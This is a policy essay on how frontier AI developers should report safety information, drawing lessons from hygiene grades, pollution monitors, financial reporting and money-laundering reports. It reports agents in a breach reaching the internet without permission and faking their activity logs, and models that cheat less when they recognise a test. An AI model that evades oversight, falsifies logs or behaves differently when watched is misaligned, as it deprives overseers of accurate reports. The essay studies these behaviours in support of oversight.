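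In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants can decide at each inspection whether to receive a public grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A restaurants tended to decline a grade, while the weaker As and the better Bs used it to stand out. The best restaurants may feel that advertising their cleanliness is beneath them. A customer who assumed the worst about every ungraded restaurant would avoid some of the cleanest kitchens.

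### Publicity for the worst offenders

A regulator can also publicise only the worst cases. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on an experiment with Yelp, the review website, and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that got one warning also became less likely to get a second.

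Publicity can also influence companies that are not its target. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, which involved similarly serious violations but led to no press release. After a press release, other nearby workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed a great many extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

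Publicity still depends on inspections, since every press release began with an inspector finding a violation. But the evidence does suggest that a regulator gets far more from an inspection if it tells other companies about the result. Handan-Nader and colleagues note that King County, by contrast, gave placards to every restaurant in an area at about the same time and issued no press releases about the worst ones.

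For frontier AI, the effect on other companies would probably be smaller. Johnson's employers might never have heard about a neighbour's fine without the press release, whereas every frontier developer heard about the Hugging Face breach. A regulator could add more by publicising violations that would otherwise stay private, such as a developer's failure to run the monitoring it promised in its own framework.

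### A grade for an AI model

Developers already give their models something like grades when they judge whether a capability has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. A hospital manager who would not read a 200-page safety report could understand a risk level, and a legislator could base a rule on it.

Diners have an unusually strong reason to read hygiene grades because they could get food poisoning themselves. The customers of an AI developer are often not the people its models might harm, so a poor safety grade would matter mainly to insurers, governments, and customers with a legal duty to take it into account.

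A single letter would also hide too much, because a model might be useless to someone making a biological weapon but very good at hacking. Separate levels for each danger would be harder to read but more useful. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the Los Angeles study, warned that health insurers given letter grades might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

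A developer that sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its model crosses the threshold is like a restaurant that inspects itself. San Diego's inspectors rounded scores up to avoid awkward conversations, and a developer may have a stronger motive for leniency if a product launch depends on the result. Independent evaluators would help, but King County's inspectors were independent of the restaurants and still became more lenient once their findings affected a public rating.

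Rounding up would also be harder to detect in AI. Researchers could see the spike at 90 because they had many thousands of scores. A few developers releasing a few models a year will never produce enough results to show such a spike, so outsiders would need the test results behind each grade, including how close the model came to the threshold.

Grading models relative to one another, as King County does with restaurants, would not solve this. Relative grades help diners choose the cleanest kitchen available, but if every frontier model could help someone build a weapon, the least dangerous would still get the top grade. It would be better to copy the county's use of outside inspectors. A government could pay a second team to test a sample of models without grading them, then compare its findings with the official grades. If the grades improved while the second team saw no change, the government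 would know that the grading had become more lenient.

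## How often to report, and on what trigger

Safety reports on AI models go out of date quickly, since a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools in a day. A law can require developers to report continuously, at fixed intervals, after certain events, or with each new release.

The Hugging Face breach shows how the trigger for a report affects what it covers and whether it arrives in time. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and by 11 July agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. A report triggered by the release of GPT-5.6 Sol would have come out on 9 July, but it would have described Sol and not the research model behind most of the attack. A report on April to June, due two weeks after the quarter ended, would have arrived three days too late, on 14 July.

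Officials would have learned of the unauthorised internet access more than a month before the breach if there had been a duty to report it within 72 hours and the team that saw it had known it was reportable. An automatic feed could have shown that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations, but an official would have had to notice that they were off.

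Reporting at fixed intervals always involves some delay. If a developer reports every 90 days, an event goes unreported for 45 days on average, plus the time it takes to write the report. Monthly reporting would cut the average wait to 15 days but triple the number of reports.

### Pollution monitors

Regulators have measured air pollution both continuously and occasionally, so it provides good evidence on how the two compare. The EPA checks whether American counties keep the tiny particles in their air below a legal limit. Many of its monitors collect particles on filters that staff have to change and analyse, so to save money the EPA lets some sites measure on only one day in six, on dates it publishes in advance.

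Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measured air pollution one day in six. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

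The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and it measures all the air between itself and the ground, not just the air people breathe. But neither limitation would produce a pattern that repeats every six days, and hardly anything else in weather or business follows a six-day cycle.

The penalties for breaking the limit fall on whole counties, so no single factory had much reason to cut pollution for a day. Local governments may have coordinated the cuts. Zou found that these governments were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The warnings were lawful and probably cleaned the air on those days, but they made the official record show cleaner air than there was on an average day.

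Daily measurement would have prevented this at a modest cost. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run one day in six, so switching all of the roughly 600 sites to daily measurement would have cost about an extra $12 million a year. Unannounced dates would also have helped, though they are harder to administer.

In China, the problem was the local officials who reported pollution figures to the central government. The government began automating the monitors in 2014, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures from just before and just after each city switched. According to the American Economic Association, the study covered 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a category of small airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed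 higher.

If the air did not change on the day of the switch, the old system had been reporting about 74% of the pollution that the machines recorded. New equipment might explain some of the difference, but accidental errors would not normally all make the air look cleaner. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the earlier figures had probably led them to protect themselves too little.

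Automated reporting does not help if someone can turn the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese cities, found that pollution readings dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with the company that ran its monitors.

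Continuous data help when an instrument can record a quantity without the company's judgement and the company controls neither the instrument nor the people who run it. An instrument can record the weight of particles in a cubic metre of air without that judgement, but estimating the chance that a model will deceive its developer depends on it. A company that sent a new estimate every hour would only be reporting its opinion more often.

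### Quarterly accounts

Reports that involve judgement have to come at intervals or after events. Most evidence on how long the intervals should be comes from company accounts, and some of it suggests that frequent reports can make companies behave worse.

The SEC required annual accounts from 1934, half-yearly accounts from 1955 and quarterly accounts from 1970. Some stock exchanges demanded quarterly accounts much earlier, so companies had to change at different times. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studied 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange made a company report more often. It compared each company with one of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly.

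After the change, companies reduced their annual investment in things like buildings and machinery by 1.5% to 1.9% of their total assets, and the reduction lasted at least five years. A company with $100 million in assets would have invested $1.5 million to $1.9 million less each year.

Productivity and sales growth also fell, which suggests that the companies had given up good projects, not that closer scrutiny had stopped managers from wasting money. The cuts were mostly in industries where investments take longer to pay off. Kraft and colleagues argue that a manager who builds a new factory may have to report several poor quarters before it earns anything. Investors cannot tell a slow project from a bad one, so a manager who worries about the share price may not build it. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, also found that frequent reports made managers modestly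 more short-sighted.

By contrast, *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found that neither introducing nor dropping a reporting rule had much effect on investment in the United Kingdom. From 2007 to 2014, the rule required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly accounts.

British companies could describe their position in words, without giving sales or profits. Kraft and colleagues think this explains the different result, because poor short-term figures are what frighten investors. That is plausible, but Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect among the companies that did publish figures. Few did, so the test was weak. It is also doubtful that results from American companies of the 1950s and 1960s apply to modern ones.

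The British rule did change what companies reported. The share of companies publishing quarterly sales and earnings fell from 16% in 2005, before the rule, to 8% in 2010. Among companies that had reported quarterly by choice, it fell from 52% to 19%. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that these companies took the regulator's acceptance of descriptions in words as a signal that they could stop giving numbers. However, more companies began to forecast their annual results, so investors also gained some information.

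California's quarterly summaries of internal risk resemble the British statements because SB 53 does not say which figures they must contain. A developer that now volunteers detailed results could reasonably decide that a few paragraphs are enough. The state could prevent this by requiring some figures every quarter, but figures can also create the pressure that Kraft and colleagues describe. A developer that installs better monitoring will probably detect more incidents for the first few quarters, and so look worse even though it is becoming safer. An official who judges it by the count would discourage that investment.

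This pressure should be weaker than for listed companies. The summaries are confidential, so investors cannot react to them, and a regulator can ask why a number rose before drawing conclusions. Reporting both the number of incidents and how much agent activity the company monitored would help readers see whether a rise meant that the agents were behaving worse or that the company was watching more of them.

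The SEC (2026) proposed on 5 May to let US public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. Companies that chose this option would file one interim report a year instead of three. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) presents the change as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public, and says companies and their investors should decide how often to report.

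The SEC's proposal to let companies report half-yearly has drawn more opposition than any other federal rule proposal, according to Zach's *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026). The SEC had not adopted it by 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts it before the end of 2026, companies whose financial year ends in December could first choose half-yearly reports in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026).

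### Four business days to report a cyberattack

Some events are too urgent to leave until the next quarterly report. Since December 2023, American listed companies have had four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident. As Merken and Scarcella explain, they must say what happened, when, how far it reached and how it is likely to affect their operations and finances.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule doesn't set a number of days for the decision. A company that spends three weeks investigating and then files four business days later may have fully complied.

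The first filings show that companies found the word "material" hard to apply. V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, reported in December 2023 that attackers had encrypted some of its systems, stolen data and disrupted its ability to fulfil orders. It called the effect on its operations material but did not yet know whether its finances would suffer. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to a foreign state had got into the email of some senior leaders, and said the incident had not materially affected its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing that month about an intrusion it had learned of roughly six weeks earlier.

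Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise used the form for material incidents to report incidents they had not found to be material. Their lawyers may have thought it safer to report too much than to be late. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors would not confuse them with material ones.

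SB 53's threshold for reporting deception by a model also depends on judgement, but there, developers who are unsure seem more likely to stay silent. This may be partly because keeping bad news from investors can cost a company far more than failing to report to California.

The cyber rule would cover only some of the AI incidents that matter. It applies to threats to a company's own systems and data, so a listed developer might not have to report that its agents had attacked someone else. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress with a more suitable trigger. It would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor describes it as a way to catch problems early and sound the alarm.

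Behaviour is a better trigger for reports than materiality because the people who see it can usually recognise it. An engineer can tell whether an agent reached the internet without permission, but needs a lawyer, and perhaps several weeks, to tell whether that was material. A behaviour trigger will produce more reports of harmless events, which can overwhelm the officials who read them unless the first report is short.

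### Models with no release date

A report tied to a model's release comes at a useful time. The developer has just tested the model, journalists and customers are paying attention, and a bad result can still delay the launch if the report is due beforehand. But a developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what a release report leaves out. It focuses on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as conducting AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining infrastructure. A misaligned model in this position could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Even if the same model is also sold to the public, a release report would cover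 little of what it does inside the company.

Release reports miss this work partly because they describe how the company made a particular product, so research that does not lead directly to that product may never appear in any report. Internal systems also change continuously, as staff train them further, connect them to new tools and put them back to work. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single natural moment to report on them.

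Under one proposal, developers would report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Fixed dates are easier to enforce. Reports after a change are more informative, but they depend on the company noticing the change and admitting that it is significant. Under the combined rule, a company that misjudges a change would report it at most 90 days late.

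Charnock and colleagues borrow the idea of a safety case to define a significant change. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to report again when something undermined its last safety case. If little had changed after 90 days, it could mostly reaffirm the old one. New kinds of privileged work would also require a report, even if the developer thought the old argument still held. Charnock and colleagues admit that significant changes may be frequent, which could tempt developers to rush their reports.

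The paper suggests 15 questions for these reports and gives priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it use for internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last question asks for a number. The others require explanation, so they suit a quarterly report much better than a live feed.

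Another suggested disclosure is the share of the computing power used to run a company's AI that goes to internal models, averaged over the month before publication. Zou's findings suggest that developers could easily manipulate this figure. Suppose internal models use 60% of the computing power in the first two months of a quarter and the developer cuts this to 30% in the third. If total use is the same each month, the true average for the quarter is 50%, but the developer would report 30%. Averaging over the whole quarter would avoid the problem and take almost no extra work.

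Developers have voluntarily disclosed some of this information. Anthropic has published a Sabotage Risk Report on the danger that its own models might undermine its work. It gave METR existing internal documents for its review and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, METR published a risk report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

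Charnock and colleagues describe METR's report as the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. It improves on a report that a developer writes alone because outsiders did the assessment and readers can compare companies. But it depended on the companies' cooperation, which they can withdraw. A regular public report on internal use, separate from any release, would be a new practice for most developers.

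### Matching the deadline to the information

Safety information is too varied for one reporting schedule. The best timing depends on whether a machine can record the information and how soon someone could act on it.

| Timing | Information that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic feed | Computing power used; whether monitoring is running; number of blocked requests | The company may control the instrument or what it counts |
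| Every quarter | Risk assessments; uses of internal models; human review of their work; patterns in near misses | News can wait up to three months |
| Before each release | Test results and safeguards for the new model | Leaves out models that stay inside the company |
| Within hours | Agents active on outsiders' systems; theft of a model's weights; a security flaw that other developers may share | Works only if the company detects the problem |

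The amount of computing power a developer uses is the best candidate for an automatic feed. Data centres already measure it, and a regulator could infer from a sudden increase that a large training run had begun. The regulator could also check the figures against electricity use or a cloud provider's records, which would make the figures harder to falsify.

The number of requests that a developer's filters block is less reliable because, although the counting is automatic, the developer decides what gets blocked. If blocked requests about biological weapons fall by half, fewer people may be asking, or the developer may have loosened its filter. The feed would also have to record every change to the filter, and a regulator would occasionally have to send the same set of test requests to see whether the filter still blocked them.

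A feed that shows whether monitoring is running would be simpler and probably more useful. It would identify which training runs and evaluations went unmonitored, without revealing what the models were thinking or doing. The American pollution monitors show that gaps in such a record may matter more than the readings, so the regulator should ask about any unexplained gap.

Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could use a feed's details of computing power to detect a new training run long before the model's release, and that companies could speed up their own shift towards internal AI research if they learned that a rival was making one. A feed should therefore go to a regulator in confidence, and the public could get a less detailed summary later.

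Quarterly reports suit information that makes sense only when viewed over time. One case of an agent ignoring an instruction may mean little, but a rise from five cases in one quarter to 40 in the next deserves an explanation. Someone has to read through the cases to decide whether they have a common cause, and would have no time to do that if each one had to be reported within hours.

A deadline of hours makes sense when the recipient can still limit the harm. If an agent is running on another company's servers, that company can block it. If agents have escaped through a flaw in common software, other developers can fix their own copies. In the first notice, the developer needs to say only what is happening, who may be affected and whom to call. It can explain the cause weeks later, as under the EU's Code of Practice.

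Fast reporting also requires someone to read the reports promptly. Hugging Face's intruders were active on Saturday 11 July. If an office had received a notice that evening but not read it until Monday, the intruders would have had another day and a half to work.

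## When reporting becomes a ritual

Suppose a developer reports to California on time every quarter that it monitors its internal agents and considers the risk acceptable. An official reads every word, and the state does nothing. The report may be a ritual, or there may be nothing to act on. The difference is whether a bad report would have made anyone act. If it would have, the reporting is useful even in a year when no one needs to act.

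Outsiders can look for signs that disclosure has become a ritual. If agents escape in July and the October report describes monitoring in the same words as the April one, the wording probably doesn't depend on the facts. Another sign is that no result has ever delayed a launch or led to a new safeguard. A third is that officials never ask follow-up questions or cite the reports in their decisions. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company might, for example, fix its monitoring but leave the description unchanged.

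A ritual report contains nothing false and deals with something that matters, so the remedies for false and unnecessary reports don't work for it. Unlike a ritual report, a false report can have a large effect. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that its experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. If so, the assurances did harm because people believed them, and the remedy is to check such statements and punish false ones. Other reports are honest but unnecessary, such as a notice that a developer has renamed its safety team, and the remedy is to stop requiring them.

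### Why disclosure fails, and when it works

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power described one way that checking becomes a ritual. In the 1980s and 1990s, audits spread in Britain from company accounts to places like hospitals and universities. Auditors couldn't easily judge the quality of surgery or teaching, so they checked whether each organisation had a system for managing quality and had kept records of using it. Organisations learned to produce these records, and the audits reassured people even though the auditors hadn't examined the surgery or teaching itself.

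Illinois could have this problem when its audits of frontier developers begin in 2028. The auditor will examine whether a company follows its own safety framework. If the framework promises only to consider certain risks "as appropriate", the auditor can correctly find that the company has complied and learn almost nothing about its models. Power's book explains how this happens but doesn't measure how often, so it justifies reading an audit's terms carefully but not giving up on audits.

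Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, go further in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. If each of these five steps independently worked 70% of the time, all five would work only 17% of the time. Lawmakers still pass such rules because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people, and the resulting documents pile up until nobody can read them all.

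Most of their examples concern ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers, patients and shoppers who click through terms and conditions. The objection is weaker for a frontier developer's report, which is more likely to reach a regulator or researcher who reads such reports professionally, though specialists run out of time too. A company may also improve simply to avoid having to report bad results. Massachusetts water suppliers cut their violations once they had to mail reports to customers, even though few customers could have switched supplier.

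Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared a range of disclosure policies and found that the successful ones set off a cycle. The information reaches people when they are making a decision, and some decide differently. The company notices, works out why, and improves to win them back. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows fit this pattern well. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did not fit it, because people who heard that the level had risen to orange didn't know what to do.

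Los Angeles restaurants were one of their success stories. Diners did respond to the cards, but later re-examination did not support the claimed fall in illness. The case exposes a gap in the theory, because if a measure doesn't track the danger, customers and companies can react to it exactly as predicted without anyone becoming safer.

Both books predict that disclosure will fail when readers can't use it, but they differ over how often lawmakers can design rules that avoid this. Whether a particular report is useful to its readers depends on four conditions that an outsider can check.

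| Condition | How to check it | A case that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable measures | Can an outsider rank two companies, or the same company in two different years? | Violations of drinking water standards |
| A reader with power to act | Who is the reader, and which decision would the report affect? | State officials with targets for refineries' toxic releases |
| A cost to the company | What does the company lose if the news is bad? | Mutual funds selling mining shares after a danger order |
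| Verification | Who, apart from the company, has seen the evidence? | Government inspectors' citations at mines |

### How banks flooded the authorities

Readers can also miss important information when they receive too many reports. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals know the figure and split their deposits to stay below it. So since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report whenever they suspect money laundering. The government leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't learn the rule. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

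*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) explains how this system can produce more reports but less information. The government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. One bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. If the fines are high enough, a cautious bank reports nearly everything, and the government can no longer tell which customers the bank really suspects.

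An invented example shows when reporting becomes a ritual. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers involve money laundering. The bank's checks flag 90 of them, along with 990 innocent transfers. If the bank reports only the 1,080 flagged transfers, one report in 12 concerns laundering. If it reports all 10,000, the figure is one in 100, the same rate the government would get by picking transfers at random.

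Now suppose each report costs the bank $50 and the government has a 10% chance of discovering laundering that the bank did not report. For a flagged transfer, reporting is worthwhile if the fine is above $6,000. For an unflagged one, which has only a one in 892 chance of being laundering, the fine must be above $446,000. Any fine between those two figures produces useful reports, because the bank reports only the flagged transfers. A fine of $1 million makes the bank report everything.

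Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. With the $1 million fine, failing to report an unflagged transfer costs the bank about $112 on average, so a fee of $100 on top of the $50 would stop it from reporting those transfers. It would still report the flagged ones, because failing to report one costs over $8,000. In the model, the fine should also be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will investigate more serious crimes harder anyway, which already raises the bank's risk of getting caught.

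The evidence for this is suggestive. Takáts (2006), in an earlier version of the same paper, points out that after the Patriot Act of 2001 fines rose and banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Estimates of the amount laundered changed little. But this doesn't show that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions, because prosecutors may have had other priorities in those years.

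The number of reports rose from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019, according to Gao et al. (2022). FinCEN reported 4.6 million in its review of fiscal year 2023, or about 12,600 a day. That total includes casinos, money transmitters and other businesses, while the earlier figures seem to cover only banks, so the real growth is smaller than it looks.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, has criticised reporting systems in several countries. Hardy summarises its conclusion in the title of *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*. But a report that helps nobody this year might still help an investigator later, when the same customer's name comes up again.

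Italian data also suggest that banks under pressure don't always file worthless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can see how a bank decides what to report, whereas a regulator can fine a bank for missed cases without examining how it makes those decisions.

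AI regulators are far from overwhelmed with reports. California's office had apparently received so few by August 2026 that a legislator wondered whether anyone was complying, and the maximum fine of $1 million is too small to frighten a large developer into reporting everything. A duty to report near misses would bring in many more reports, but Takáts's model fits AI poorly in two ways. Banks in the model can send only a short signal, whereas an AI developer can attach an explanation. The banks also can't prove later what they knew at the time, but an AI developer's agents leave logs that a regulator can use to check whether the company's judgement was reasonable.

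Over-reporting is a greater danger within each document. A developer's lawyers have the same reason to mention every conceivable risk as lawyers who write annual reports. Takáts notes that customers ignore product warnings when they see too many.

### Reports that are hard to compare

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to compare what AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

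The drop in the average exaggerates the change, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new companies and made several indicators stricter. The index team also had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but it didn't in 2025, even though it was one of the top three scorers.

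A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, because many of the indicators have little to do with danger. The findings on testing are more relevant here. Companies usually published the results of their risk tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model can score higher because it saw the questions in training, so if one developer reports a score of 80% and another 70%, a reader can't tell which model is more capable.

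Requiring more detail would solve only part of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The blueprint calls for comparable transparency reports, which depend on such methods. Until they are developed, a regulator can at least make each developer repeat the same test from one report to the next and explain any change.

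Safety frameworks are easier to compare because anyone can read what a company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These are low marks by a demanding standard, and companies only began writing such frameworks a few years ago. The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgement and measure what companies have promised, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But the demanding standard can't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

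The most damaging criticism is that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important actions, such as pausing development, and set limits at "severe" or "acceptable" risk without explaining how to measure it. Some companies have weakened their commitments without giving clear reasons. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

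A document that changes what engineers do is useful, not just a ritual, even if no outsider can enforce it. The problem is that California's law treats the framework as the thing to enforce.

### The missing risk tiers

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tested how enforceable these promises are by accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

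In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI more broadly of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet California and EU requirements. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning either a tier in any category.

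OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It had assessed both models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level under the older framework, so readers did get a serious warning about that danger. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

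The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports both sides. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but does not explicitly promise to publish the tiers. It uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Leaving out a tier may therefore not break the law by itself.

The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI writes in the same framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be. If it made that estimate for GPT-5.6, it should have published some details. If it did not, it seems to have departed from the framework. OpenAI could still argue that it covered the subject under another heading, and no court has ruled on any of this.

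A published tier would have been useful in July. A model in the lowest tier for loss of control deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have heavily prompted it to, while one in the middle tier can reliably evade several methods of detection. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and independent reviewers later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Without a published tier, outsiders had no prediction to compare with what happened. If OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 in the lowest tier on 9 July, they could have asked in August whether the company's tests had missed something.

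This episode is also some evidence that public reports can work. The Midas Project found the gap by comparing two sets of documents that OpenAI had published, which it could not have done if OpenAI had given the framework to the state in confidence. The group can tell journalists what it finds, but only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the caption of his November lawsuit cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead.

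OpenAI was open to criticism because it had described specific tiers. A company that promised only to "take appropriate account of" loss of control would have given critics nothing to check, so the next developer has an incentive to be vague. Regulators could weaken that incentive by interpreting ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

### What a bad report costs

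A company has little reason to improve its reports, or the practices they describe, unless someone important to it reacts to them. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the theory in *Full Disclosure*, because a bank or hospital may have a compliance department that asks for documents before it buys an AI system. With only 13 companies, the pattern could have other causes. For example, smaller companies may have fewer secrets that their rivals would want.

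Large customers could ask developers about the dangers of their models as well as about data. If a government refused to buy any model without a published loss-of-control assessment, developers would have a clearer reason to write one than a $1 million fine gives them. OpenAI's blueprint includes a similar requirement for government purchases, although the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it too relies on evaluation methods that don't exist yet.

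Regulators have the most power to impose consequences, but many lack the means to use a report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks, using public information up to August 2026. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

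### Tests that models recognise

Even a specific, honest report that a regulator has checked can mislead if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. In work published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model often considered that it might be under evaluation. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider problem, in which several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

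*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, examines figures Anthropic published on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked at the model's internal workings during automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers don't know how far to discount the other results.

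A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used only one task, and calls it very tentative.

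If the same thing happened in a developer's official tests, the developer could truthfully report a cheating rate of 7% for a model that cheats almost five times as often in use. The air in some American counties was similarly cleaner on days when the monitors were running, but local governments had a reason to influence those readings, whereas the developer may have done nothing wrong. An auditor who repeated the test would get the same 7%, so ordinary verification would confirm that the developer reported the result correctly, but not that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

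Developers can at least make this uncertainty visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also splits its argument about dangerous misbehaviour into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An expert can dispute a claim that specific and say what evidence would refute it, which isn't possible with a promise to manage risk appropriately.

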